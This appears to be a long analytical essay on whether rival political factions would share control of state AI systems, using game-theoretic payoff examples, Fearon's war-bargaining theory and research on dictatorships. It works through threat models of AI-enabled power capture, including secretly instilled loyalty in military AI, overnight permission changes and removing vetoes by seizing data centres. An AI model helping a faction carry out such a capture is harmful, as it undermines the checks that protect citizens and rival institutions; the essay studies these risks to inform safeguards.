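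Taking turns is another way to share something indivisible. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, compares elections to repeated coin tosses in which the winner gets more than half of the benefits and the loser gets the rest. Losers may accept the result because they expect to win some of the later tosses, and winners may leave office peacefully because clinging to power would provoke violence. Forethought's contest happens only once, so its loser has no later chance to win. Ordinary domestic politics is closer to Przeworski's version. Each contest matters less because there will be others, so factions have less need to share the AI, but they can also more easily accept a rule that gives command of it to the next winner. Neither effect would hold if the first winner could use the AI to prevent another contest.

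Factions are also less fixed than countries. Officials change allegiance, and factions merge, split or disappear when their leaders retire. A general who does not know which faction he will belong to in ten years has reason to want rules that protect all of them. In this respect he resembles Harsanyi's imagined chooser more closely than the United States or China does.

The general can still be fairly sure that he will belong to the elite, so uncertainty gives him no selfish reason to protect people outside it. In the work that McFaul reviews, pacts between dictatorships and their opponents typically limit outsiders' participation, and the theorists thought that this helped the pacts succeed. Factions bargaining over state AI might similarly require a committee vote before the police AI investigates a senior official, but let it track protesters, journalists and members of banned organisations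 without one. They would have a reason to extend the protection to these groups only if they thought a defeated faction might lose its elite status altogether, which is a realistic fear in some one-party states.

### Experiments with rules for an AI assistant

The rivals Forethought describes share resources because they dislike risk. People may also choose differently behind a veil of ignorance because it makes them think about fairness. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They ran five online experiments with 2,508 participants, recruited in the United Kingdom through the research platform Prolific, and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

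Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money. The experimenters randomly assigned the members to fields with many or few trees. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would follow the principle of helping the worst-off members or that of collecting as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those who already had the best fields. Some participants chose before they learned which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

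In the first experiment, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were about nine times as high among participants who did not yet know their field. The sample was small, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about three to thirty-eight. In two larger experiments, one of which let participants play the harvest as a video game, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. In all three, the other members of each participant's group were computer programs, but participants believed they were human. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told participants the truth, and the veil still had an effect. In the fifth, they replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant difference between the groups.

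After the harvest, participants received a new field and said which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. Some who had chosen to help the worst off now had a good field, so they stood to gain by switching. In the second experiment, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Of the few who had chosen maximum output behind the veil, only 29 per cent kept it when their new field gave them a reason to switch.

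Participants also gave reasons for their choices and answered questions about their attitudes to risk. In the first experiment, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. Participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying decisions made on other grounds. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that people behind a veil share mainly because they fear losing.

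If people stand by a choice made behind the veil because it seems fair, rival factions may be less likely to do so. When participants knew that the other members were computer programs, the veil no longer had a significant effect on whether they kept their original principle. That experiment was too small to rule out an effect, but factions that see each other as enemies may also feel little obligation to be fair.

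Participants also had only two principles to choose from. Weidinger and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which Norman Frohlich and others found support for mixed principles that guarantee everyone a minimum and then aim for a high total. A bargain over state AI might well take this form. The factions could agree that nobody may use the AI to imprison rivals or exclude them from future contests, and otherwise let the winner govern with it.

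In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers caution that they studied one very specific situation, an AI helping with a harvest, and say they would like to see the experiment repeated with other uses of AI and in other cultures.

The participants' situation differed even more from that of a ruling elite. The most a participant could earn from the harvest was £1.50, whereas a faction leader's career, and perhaps freedom, would depend on the outcome. Participants got their fields by chance, while leaders have usually spent years competing for their positions and know a good deal about their prospects. Each participant chose the principle alone and anonymously, without having to persuade or trust a rival, and the assistant then followed it. No participant could take over the assistant and keep all its trees, the option a confident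 faction would be considering.

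## Capture: why a confident faction races to control the AI

Insurance theory treats a party's chance of losing office as fixed, but capturing state AI could cut that chance almost to nothing. A party with sole command of the police AI could arrest the opposition's candidates and break up the protests that followed. If the party also commanded the army's AI, it could ignore an election result. A faction that expects to capture these systems has little reason to share control of them as insurance against losing office.

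An incumbent might also entrench itself without force. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models two opposed elites that alternate in power and use AI to shift public opinion. Each needs a majority to carry out its policies, and large shifts in opinion are disproportionately harder to produce than small ones. An elite that expects to hand over power therefore has an incentive to push opinion into a "semi-lock" region, so far from an even split that its rival would find it too hard to build a new majority. A competing incentive is to move opinion back towards the middle, where either side can easily tip it. The model shows how the prospect of losing power can lead to entrenchment, but it doesn't show whether the elites would prefer limits, because they have no way to agree on them.

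### What an attempt has to offer

The governing party from the earlier example values office at 100 without limits and 80 with them. It values opposition under limits at 40, and defeat by a rival with unrestricted AI at −200. It has a 30 per cent chance of losing the next election. The party can accept limits, leave the AI to whoever wins, or attempt capture. With probability s, the attempt succeeds and the party stays in office without limits. If it fails, the rival takes over the AI and the party's payoff is −200.

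| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Accept limits | 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 | 68 |
| Leave the AI to the election winner | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−200) | 10 |
| Attempt capture | 100s − 200(1 − s) | 300s − 200 |

Leaving the AI to the winner is by far the worst of the choices that look safe. Attempting capture is better than that whenever s is above 70 per cent, the party's ordinary chance of staying in office, but it is better than shared control only when s is above about 89 per cent.

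If defeat were worth 0, as it was before the example included AI, capture would beat shared control once its chance of success passed 68 per cent. (Leaving the AI to the winner would then be worth 70, so capture would need a chance above 70 per cent to beat that too.) Making defeat worse raises the threshold for beating shared control to about 95 per cent when defeat is worth −500 and 97 per cent when it is worth −1,000, but never to 100. The prospect of a terrible defeat therefore deters a party that doubts its plan but hardly affects one that is sure the plan will work.

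A lasting victory lowers the threshold. Suppose the party values each term two thirds as much as the one before, so that an endless series of terms is worth three times the first. Permanent office without limits is then worth 300, and shared control, with the same odds at every election, is worth 204. If −200 covers all the consequences of a defeat, the party should attempt capture when s is above about 81 per cent.

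Capture depends on a party's confidence that the attempt will succeed, which it can have even if it expects to do badly with voters. If the party had a 60 per cent chance of losing the election, shared control would be worth only 56 to it, and the chance of success needed to make capture worthwhile would fall from 89 to about 85 per cent. An unpopular party that runs the ministry maintaining the AI might have both the most reason to want the protection of shared control and the best chance of seizing the AI instead.

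### Rivals who both expect to win

One confident faction may still accept an unequal deal if its rivals agree that it is likely to win. Bargaining gets harder when several factions are confident at once. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two players dividing $100. Either can refuse to settle and fight for the whole sum, which costs each side $20. At even odds, a fight is worth an average of $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. But if each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split of $100 will satisfy both.

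Rivals are mutually optimistic when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 per cent. They may still settle if the excess is small. In Fearon's example, the two estimates have to add up to more than 140 per cent before the disagreement outweighs the $40 that a fight would cost.

Risk aversion leaves room for disagreement in a similar way. In Forethought's model of a contest between great powers, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. How much optimism a deal can survive depends on how the two sides value those units:

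| How each side values resources | It refuses half if its own chance is above | Least it accepts if it sees an 80% chance | Can two such sides agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the logarithm | 92% | 1,585 | Yes |
| By the square root | 70% | 6,432 | No |
| In proportion to the amount | 50% | 8,000 | No |

When both sides are confident enough to refuse half, their minimum demands add up to more than the total, so no division can satisfy both. With logarithmic values, rivals can be very overconfident and still settle. If one side puts its chance of winning at 95 per cent and the other at 85, their minimum demands are 6,310 and 2,512 units, which leaves almost 1,200 to bargain over. Factions that are indifferent to risk cannot settle if their estimated chances add up to more than 100 per cent, unless fighting would cause significant losses.

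Sensible rivals may disagree widely about who will win because leaders believe their own propaganda, or because the question is so complicated that analysts read the same evidence differently. Fearon accepts that both happen but regards neither as fully rational. Strictly rational rivals with the same information would reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, one side must know something the other does not. They could settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide the strengths it would rely on in a fight.

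Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff gave his side even odds if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. Sharing this information might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but Russian leaders had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a convincing account of Japan's war plan would have helped Russia win.

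A faction that had secretly made the army's AI loyal to it would face the same difficulty. It would know that its chances of winning power were much better than its rivals thought, so it would expect a larger share of control. But explaining why would prompt them to find and remove the hidden loyalty. If it only hinted at a secret advantage, they might well think it was bluffing.

AI gives rivals more room to disagree about who would win. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to a possible war between people and AI systems. He argues that the two sides could easily misjudge their chances because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the weapons would be new. Factions that use AI against each other would face both problems. No general has fought a campaign with these systems, and a test of the police AI is a poor guide to how it would perform against the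 army's.

Some factions will also see new capabilities before others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that might agree to slow their research, and assumes that rivals can observe a firm's internal progress only after a lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before anybody responds and gain more from breaking the agreement. A faction allied with a leading AI company could have this advantage over a parliament or a general staff that sees only released products.

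Theorists disagree about whether mutual optimism can lead rational opponents to war. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar 2010) responds to Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who proved that war cannot occur in equilibrium in a certain class of models. Roughly, a leader who sees that a well-informed opponent is also willing to fight should become less sure of winning. But in these models either side can keep the peace alone, even if its opponent strictly prefers war. That assumption does not fit capture, because a faction cannot stop a rival from secretly trying to capture the AI just by not trying itself.

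Factions can also end up fighting when they agree on each side's chances of winning. In another of Fearon's models, one state changes the status quo and the other must either accept the change or go to war. If the first state doesn't know how much its opponent wants to avoid war, its best move usually carries some risk of one, because the gain from taking slightly more outweighs the slightly higher risk. Similarly, a leader's circle might give the leader's private office "emergency" access to the police AI, then extend that access a little at a time. It could misjudge how much the other factions would tolerate and provoke a fight.

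### Factions that want everything

In arguing that a settlement should exist, Fearon assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their states. He doubts that many leaders have been compulsive gamblers of this kind, though Hitler may have been one. If a faction does have such preferences, bargaining can fail even if nobody misjudges the odds. Suppose its utility rises with the square of its resources, so that the whole prize is worth four times as much as half of it. It will refuse half if its chance of total victory is above 25 per cent. Even if two such factions agreed that their odds were even, each would demand about 7,071 of the 10,000 units.

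A faction may race to control the AI even if it doesn't like risk for its own sake. It may see almost no value in sharing power because it believes its rivals are leading the country to damnation, or because its leader regards every veto as an insult. Outsiders will struggle to tell such factions from ordinary ones that talk tough to get better terms.

In principle, a dispute over something indivisible could also end in a fight. Fearon thinks few disputes are of this kind, because the parties can usually add payments, link the dispute to other issues or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts among families.

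A more serious obstacle is that some concessions make the recipient stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. The two countries went to war that winter. Access to the team that trains the police AI could be such a concession. A faction's request for access to check the system for bias might look modest, but granting it could give that faction the means to take the rest.

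Even the body that enforces the deal may become a target. Forethought observes that an enforcer strong enough to hold two great powers to a deal would be the most valuable thing for either of them to capture, which is one reason the world has never had one. It hopes the two sides could jointly design tamper-resistant AI to run the enforcer. Factions sharing control of a single state's AI would need something similar before any of them was ready to attempt a capture.

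### The advantage of moving first

Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings do not help, because the first betrayal kills the person who would retaliate. This is the main difference from Stephenson's account of courts, in which parties restrain themselves because the loser of one contest survives to compete in the next.

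This matters more when a side gains more by striking first. In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first has a 65 per cent chance of winning and whoever waits has only 35. After the $20 cost, a surprise attack is worth $45. Each player now needs at least that much to leave the other alone, so a stable split must give each between $45 and $55, rather than between $30 and $70. If striking first gives an 80 per cent chance of winning, each needs at least $60, so no split of the $100 is stable. Both would still prefer sharing to an open fight, but neither could trust the other not to launch a surprise attack.

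In general, peace breaks down when the advantage of striking first rather than second is worth more than the combined cost of fighting. This is worrying for state AI because some forms of capture, such as a few engineers changing a system's permissions overnight, could destroy very little. If each side's cost were $5 instead of $20, an advantage of just over 10 percentage points would make every split unstable.

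Fearon does not think that wars often start this way. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not reason that somebody was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks a first-strike advantage mostly makes other problems worse by leaving fewer acceptable settlements. By contrast, he argues, weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely without favouring the attacker can make war less attractive to states that care most about survival. By the same reasoning, AI could greatly raise the stakes and still encourage factions to share control, provided that a surprise attempt to seize it had no advantage.

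Rival factions within one country can usually leave each other alone because the courts, police and army would punish whichever attacked first. These institutions protect them less when the AI that the factions want to capture runs the police and the army.

### When fear of capture leads to capture

A faction may try to capture the AI mainly to stop someone else from capturing it. International relations scholars call this kind of problem the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, it makes others less safe, and they respond in kind. A governing party that fears a coup by AI executives might appoint loyal officials to oversee the companies. The party could honestly regard this as a safeguard, while the opposition saw it as the first stage of a coup.

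In the payoff example, even a small fear of the rival can justify trying to capture the AI. Let r be the chance that the rival captures the AI while the party keeps to shared control. Shared control is worth 68 if the rival does not capture the AI and −200 if it does, for an average of 68 − 268r. Suppose the party gives its own attempt an 80 per cent chance of success, which makes an attempt worth 40. A party that trusts its rival should then keep to shared control, but once r rises above about 10 per cent, it should strike. If the rival is in the same position and can follow the same reasoning, it will expect the party to be nervous, which gives it a reason to be nervous too.

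Fearon is sceptical of arguments that rely on mutual fear alone. If both sides prefer peace as long as the other keeps it, they should be able to resolve the problem by talking. This objection is fair when each side can see what the other is doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model of AI firms, each firm would like to stop advancing if and only if its rivals stop, provided the risk of disaster is high enough compared with profits. But when monitoring is imperfect, this becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds on in the hope that the others will give way. Factions would have at least as much trouble monitoring each other, since preparations for capture could consist of a few lines in a training file.

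A faction that prepares to defend itself must also consider how its preparations affect its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on states competing to build AI with general human abilities, argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that people may overestimate what the winner would gain. In the payoff example, preparations that raised the rival's chance of capture from 5 to 15 per cent would lower the party's payoff by about 27 points, more than the 20 it gives up in office by accepting limits. Defensive preparations can therefore leave a party worse off even if it never intends to use them.

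### How much rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a related competition, in which developers race to build powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of precautions. Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The more precautions the winner took, the more likely its AI is to work safely. If it does not, it causes a disaster, which is the worst outcome for every team.

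Armstrong and his co-authors found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. Suppose two teams regard defeat as no better than disaster, and their capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the speed gained by dropping all precautions. Their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A leader who can see that a rival is close has to cut precautions to stay ahead, while one who can see a wide gap can be careful. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, it is 60 per cent even when none of them knows any capabilities.

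*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar conclusions about two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. It finds that both are more inclined to race when they are nearly equal, because a small burst of speed could decide the outcome. When one state is clearly ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races to catch up. Uncertainty about the technology makes a lead less decisive and widens the range of conditions in which both will pause. For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if losing control of the AI would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Doubling the uncertainty lowers this threshold to about 0.8.

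These models support the idea that uncertainty encourages restraint, but they are weaker evidence that it encourages sharing power. A state that pauses with a big lead still expects to win, so it gives up very little, whereas shared control would require it to give up the victory itself. The models therefore give factions reason to worry about rivals who are level with them or slightly behind, but provide little evidence on whether a faction far ahead would accept shared control. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single actor. They acknowledge that a ruling party facing an election has its own contest to win, which may push it towards choices that harm the country in the long run.

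People may not weigh risks as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

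The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that personal attitudes to risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. In a further analysis of 338 participants, the opponent's previous choice was the best predictor of what a participant did. The odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Participants who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead, although this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers had not planned these tests, and the participants were not competing for control of a state. Still, the findings suggest that a faction's conduct may depend less on its general dislike of risk than on whether it sees a rival cheating or pulling ahead.

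### Accomplices, and AI that might not obey

The case for capture depends on s being high, and plotters have good reasons to doubt that it is. They need accomplices, any of whom might warn the other factions. If a plan requires ten people and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of staying loyal, the chance that nobody talks is about 82 per cent. Even if nothing else went wrong, s would be below the 89 per cent threshold for the party in the example. Accomplices also have more reason to talk than in an ordinary coup, because a leader with obedient AI may no longer need them.

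AI could reduce the number of accomplices a plot needs. With five people instead of ten, the same calculation gives about a 90 per cent chance of success, just enough to justify an attempt. But the plotters would be relying on the AI to replace the other five, and it might not obey. Its developers may have trained it to refuse illegal seizures of power, or another faction may already control it. If the plotters put the chance of obedience at 95 per cent, their overall chance of success drops to about 86 per cent, and shared control is again the better choice.

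They would find it hard to remove this doubt. A small test might not reveal how thousands of systems would behave when judges and generals sent them contrary orders, and a large one could expose the plot. They would also have less time to test if they feared that a rival would try first. Rules that make unauthorised orders likely to fail could therefore protect shared control even if they are imperfect, as long as they keep every faction's estimate of s below its threshold.

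A faction decides whether to act based on its own estimate of success, even if that estimate is wrong. Plotters who trust their accomplices too much, or who have been misled by an AI that performed well in rehearsal, will go ahead with a plan that a better-informed faction would drop. The danger grows with the number of factions able to try. If four factions each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that they would succeed, the chance that at least one did so would be about 34 per cent.

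## The rival explanation: power is shared only when allies can punish the ruler

Plotters may leave shared control alone because they fear their plan would fail. Boix, Svolik and several other political scientists who study dictatorship think that rulers in general share power out of a similar fear, that their allies would rebel. If they are right, shared control of state AI depends on whether the other factions could still stop a leader who tried to take sole control.

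Svolik's figures on the removal of dictators show that they have good reason to fear their allies. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) still gives palace coups and the breakdown of the ruler's support coalition as its examples of internal threats to dictatorships.

### How the threat of rebellion works

Svolik's *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009) models a dictator and a ruling coalition who govern together. The dictator can use his position to take power from the coalition, which may try to deter him by threatening a coup.

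In a hypothetical example, a leader shares power with the heads of the army and the security ministry. They value the bargain at 40 if he keeps it and at 10 if he breaks it. A successful rebellion is worth 70 to them and a failed one −50. They would rebel against a leader who cheated if their chance of success were above 50 per cent. If it were above 75 per cent, they would rebel even against a leader who kept every promise. Power-sharing is stable only when their chance of success is between those two figures, because they are then strong enough to punish cheating but not so strong that they would rather rule without him.

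The allies also have to know that the leader has cheated, but much of what dictators do is secret. An army chief who learns that the leader's office has replaced two colonels may not know whether this is a routine rotation or the start of a purge. With a 60 per cent chance of success, rebelling is worth 22 to the allies, so they should rebel only if they are more than 60 per cent sure that the leader has broken the bargain. A leader can safely take more power by keeping their suspicion below that level, while an honest leader may face a coup if it rises above it.

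Each successful power grab makes the next one safer for the ruler. If losing the colonels cuts the allies' chance of success to 54 per cent, they now need to be 84 per cent sure the ruler is cheating before they rebel. If another round of replacements cuts it to 48 per cent, they should not rebel even when they are certain. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies can credibly threaten a coup, and "established" once the dictator is too powerful for that. Stalin went from the first to the second. He began as one member of a collective leadership, and by the end of 1940 none of the others who had been on the Politburo when Lenin died were still alive.

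Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2013), explain how councils, parties and legislatures can help. Regular meetings and formal rules let the allies see more of what the leader is doing. They also make some violations obvious, such as canceling a required meeting or staying on after his term has ended. The allies can then punish real cheating early and are less likely to rebel by mistake, so even the leader may prefer to have a council.

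But the council only works if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. If they had only a 40 per cent chance of success, rebelling would be worth −2 to them, and they would accept a broken bargain worth 10 even if they knew from the minutes that the leader had cheated. Boix and Svolik therefore expect such institutions to fail when the balance of power shifts too far towards the dictator. Similarly, a committee that reviews every order to the police AI would not restrain the leader if its members could do nothing about what they found.

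### Why factions spare a rival they could expel

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), explain restraint with a model in which everyone knows, without uncertainty, how powerful everyone else is. Any group with more than half of the ruling coalition's power can expel the rest, and nobody can make a binding promise not to expel more people later. Each member wants above all to stay in the coalition, and then to share power with as few others as possible.

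If three factions have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to take part, so all three remain. Even the strongest faction can be expelled if it isn't strong enough to win alone. If a fourth faction with a strength of 10 joined, the original three, with a combined strength of 12, would expel it because they would still be safe from each other afterward.

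The three factions share power even though they know exactly who would win each fight, which is a problem for the view that sharing depends on uncertainty. Their arrangement is also fragile. If a new AI system raised the strongest faction's strength from 5 to 8, that faction would outweigh the other two together and could expel them both. Under these rules, a faction becomes dangerous to the others when it holds more than half of the total strength, and a single large contract for military AI might be enough to give it that majority.

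### Making a broken promise expensive

Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, define power sharing more strictly than most scholars do. Under their definition, a deal must divide the benefits of ruling and also shift enough power that the ruler would suffer for breaking it. Saudi citizens, for example, get well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs give them no way to hold the ruler to the bargain. Meng and colleagues call this a "pure spoils transfer". A ministry that may use the state's AI only for as long as the leader allows it has received much the same thing.

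Institutions can sometimes punish a ruler who tries to take sole control. After 1688, the English Parliament approved budgets for one year at a time, and if it refused a new budget, the old one did not continue automatically. It also controlled military funding, so the Crown had to keep returning for its consent. Factions could copy this by building military AI that stops accepting orders unless a collective body renews its authorisation every year. A leader who wanted sole control would then have to defeat the safeguard, whereas under an ordinary rule the other factions would have to organise to stop him.

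This works only if the institution is hard to override. Where institutions are weak, a ruler can easily close the legislature or fill the court with supporters, so nobody believes a promise to respect them. Meng and colleagues call this a Catch-22. In Sudan, the military promised in 2019 to hold elections within 39 months, but nothing could hold it to the promise, and it was still in power in 2022. An institution's origins often matter too. A party that existed before the regime took power usually has its own base and can restrain the leader, while one founded by a sitting president is typically a personal tool. An AI oversight board that a leader has created and staffed would probably be a personal tool too.

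The alternative is to give the allies some force of their own. A ruler can appoint an ally as defence minister, or let former rebels keep their weapons. This makes the ruler's promises more believable because the allies can defend what they have received, but they can also use the same force to attack. Iraq's Kurds had a militia, the Peshmerga, that could fight back if Baghdad broke its autonomy deals with them. When Baghdad was weak after the wars of 1991 and 2003, the Kurds' existing government and army helped them become independent in practice, though not formally.

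Meng and colleagues conclude that a ruler will share power only if the allies can punish a refusal, would leave the ruler in peace after sharing, and would not demand more than the ruler is willing to give up. Some rulers may refuse even when sharing would keep them safe, because they prefer several years of unrestricted plunder, followed by a likely overthrow, to a long reign under constraints.

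A ruler's strength on taking office also matters. Cameroon's first president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, lacked broad support and was easy to depose, and rulers that weak have little choice but to share power. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire took office as a founding father. Rulers that strong can govern without constraints because their rivals pose little threat from the beginning.

Allies can also punish a ruler by leaving. Medieval monarchs gave towns seats in parliament partly because merchants could hide their wealth from tax collectors. An AI company might have similar leverage over a government that depended on its engineers and updates, but it would lose much of that leverage once the government had its own copy of the model and people or AI who could maintain it.

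### Elites who can see defeat coming

Research on courts also challenges insurance theory. Hirschl (2004), in *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism*, accepts that politicians may create strong courts as insurance when a country is leaving dictatorship and hardly anyone can predict who will govern. But several countries strengthened their courts without any change of regime. *From Democracy to Juristocracy*, a review essay, lists the four former British colonies that Hirschl's book concentrates on: Canada, Israel, South Africa and New Zealand.

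According to Hirschl, the politicians behind such reforms often belonged to a long-dominant elite that could see groups it had excluded gaining influence in elected bodies. While the elite still had the power, it moved important decisions to judges who shared its outlook. Business leaders joined in because constitutional rights could protect them from regulation, and senior judges joined because they would gain influence. Hirschl calls this "hegemonic preservation". It is most likely when the public regards judges as impartial, the elite largely controls their appointment, and their rulings predictably match the elite's preferences.

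Israel's constitutional reform of 1992 is one of Hirschl's main examples. Leading members of the governing Likud party passed it with members of the opposition Labour and Meretz parties. If each party had been insuring itself against the other, it would be hard to explain why they all wanted the reform at the same time. Hirschl argues that they shared an interest in protecting the values of a secular middle class against rising competitors. The evidence from Mexico is more ambiguous. Its ruling party strengthened the Supreme Court in 1994 as its opponents gained popularity, and lost the presidency in 2000. Hirschl interprets the reform as an attempt to preserve the party's influence over the judiciary, but a party insuring itself against defeat would have acted in much the same way.

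The two theories are hard to separate because a party that expects to lose also has the strongest reason to want limits as insurance. In the original payoff example, without AI, a party with a 90 per cent chance of losing averages 44 under limits and 10 without them. It would want limits even more if it were certain to lose. Its rival expects to govern and averages 76 under limits and 90 without them, so it would never agree to them in advance. The declining party therefore has to impose the limits before it leaves office and hope that the rival would lose more than it gained by removing them.

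Hirschl's account also implies that these limits will be biased. A party that doesn't know whether it will win wants a court that is fair to whoever loses, while a declining elite wants one that continues to favour it. With state AI, a government that expected to lose to a new populist movement might hand control to a board of judges, engineers and career officials, with long terms and the sole right to retrain the systems. The board might refuse illegal orders from everyone but also block the new government's lawful programme. The movement's supporters would then have reason to say that people they could not vote out had captured the systems.

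### Telling the explanations apart

Rivals who are unsure who will win power are often evenly matched as well. Cases where uncertainty or a balance of force is present without the other could therefore help separate insurance theory from the view that allies must be able to punish the ruler.

| Situation | Insurance theory expects | If sharing depends on punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Forces are balanced and nobody knows who will rule next | Sharing | Sharing |
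| Forces are balanced but everyone knows who will rule next | The likely winner resists limits | Sharing |
| Nobody knows who will rule next but one side holds all the weapons | Factions want limits and try to agree on them | Promises that do not last |
| Everyone knows who will rule next and that side holds all the weapons | No sharing | No sharing |

The third situation could arise under an ageing dictator who commands all the armed forces and has not said who will succeed him. Everyone around him might want protection from his successor, and he might want it for his own family. But until he died, nobody could make him keep an agreement that no longer suited him.

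Mexico's informal rule for presidential succession left some useful uncertainty about who would win power. For decades each president served one six-year term and then chose his successor. Meng and colleagues note that this rule ended violent struggles over the succession, although the next president was known in advance and a chosen heir may be tempted to take power early. Nobody knew whom the heir would choose six years later, so ambitious politicians who had lost one contest had reason to stay loyal and wait for the next.

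Another weakness of this kind of evidence is that nobody has to carry out a threat of rebellion that works. An outsider watching a leader obey a council for twenty years may be unable to tell whether the leader fears a coup, expects to need the council's protection later, or has come to accept the rules. Meng and colleagues consider it an open question whether dictatorships can move from armed threats to rules that hold on their own.

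### When AI replaces the allies

Obedient AI would weaken the allies' threat to rebel. If the leader's AI cut their chance of success from 60 to 10 per cent, rebelling would be worth −38 to them. The leader could then take away everything they had gained from the bargain, and much more, before rebelling became the better choice. Their uncertainty about who would rule in ten years would not improve their chance of winning. Sharing should therefore collapse as AI takes over the army and police, even if all the factions would prefer it to continue.

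AI that was both capable and obedient would also free a leader from having to choose between loyalty and competence. Egorov and Sonin link dictators' habit of hiring loyalists for jobs that require competence to their fear of losing power. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), AI also greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance, so a leader could watch for plots using far fewer people who might join one.

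AI could also make violations easier to see, because a system can record every order, which no security ministry staffed by people has managed to do. The allies Boix and Svolik describe would benefit from such records, but the records would be of little use to factions that could no longer act on them.

Allies could keep the means to punish the ruler if each had a real veto over the AI. The veto would have to stop the AI from acting, and the ruler must not be able to remove it by retraining the system, replacing the official who held it or switching to another model. An official who can object but cannot halt the system does not have such a veto, and neither does one who approves everything. Sania and colleagues compared six systems for surveillance, policing and military targeting in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found that weak compliance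 by users can nullify human oversight, and that centralised systems under executive direction, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight.

A well-designed veto might avoid the main danger of arming one's allies, which is that a defence minister who can use troops to protect his position can also use them to overthrow the leader. If an AI army needs consent from both the leader and the minister, neither can use it against the other. Human armies can also have joint command, but soldiers may follow one commander when the two disagree. With an AI army, developers could try to build the requirement for both approvals into the machines.

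This protection has limits. A faction with loyal human troops could use its veto to disable the AI army and then attack. Rivals could also block each other during an invasion. A leader might seize the data centre and force the engineers to remove the veto, and the arrangement would then depend on whether anyone armed was willing to stop him. Factions cannot avoid the Catch-22 of weak institutions just by putting their rules into software. They would also have to make the system hard to change and keep some force outside the leader's control that could respond to tampering.

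### The wish to share and the means to enforce it

A defender of insurance theory can accept most of this and still argue that uncertainty matters. Stephenson's account of courts already includes a punishment, since a government that defies the judges can expect its opponents to do the same when they take office. Elections give the opposition a chance to retaliate without an army. Uncertainty about who will win makes factions want limits on power, and some balance of power lets them enforce those limits.

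The combination also makes the ruler more willing to share power, which the threat of rebellion alone may not do. A leader restrained only by fear will look for ways around the council and cheat whenever the allies cannot see, but one who may need the council's protection after losing office has a reason to keep it strong. The two leaders might behave identically for years, but only the first would want to abolish the council once rebellion became impossible.

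Established democracies are the hardest cases to interpret because both explanations fit them. Opposition parties have no armies, yet governments obey courts and leave office when they lose. Insurance theorists can say that governments do this because they expect future elections. Those who think force is decisive can answer that a president who ignored an election result would need soldiers and police to cooperate, and many would refuse. Democracies have so far had both regular elections and people who could refuse. An army of obedient AI would replace those people but leave the elections in place, at least until a government decided to ignore a result.

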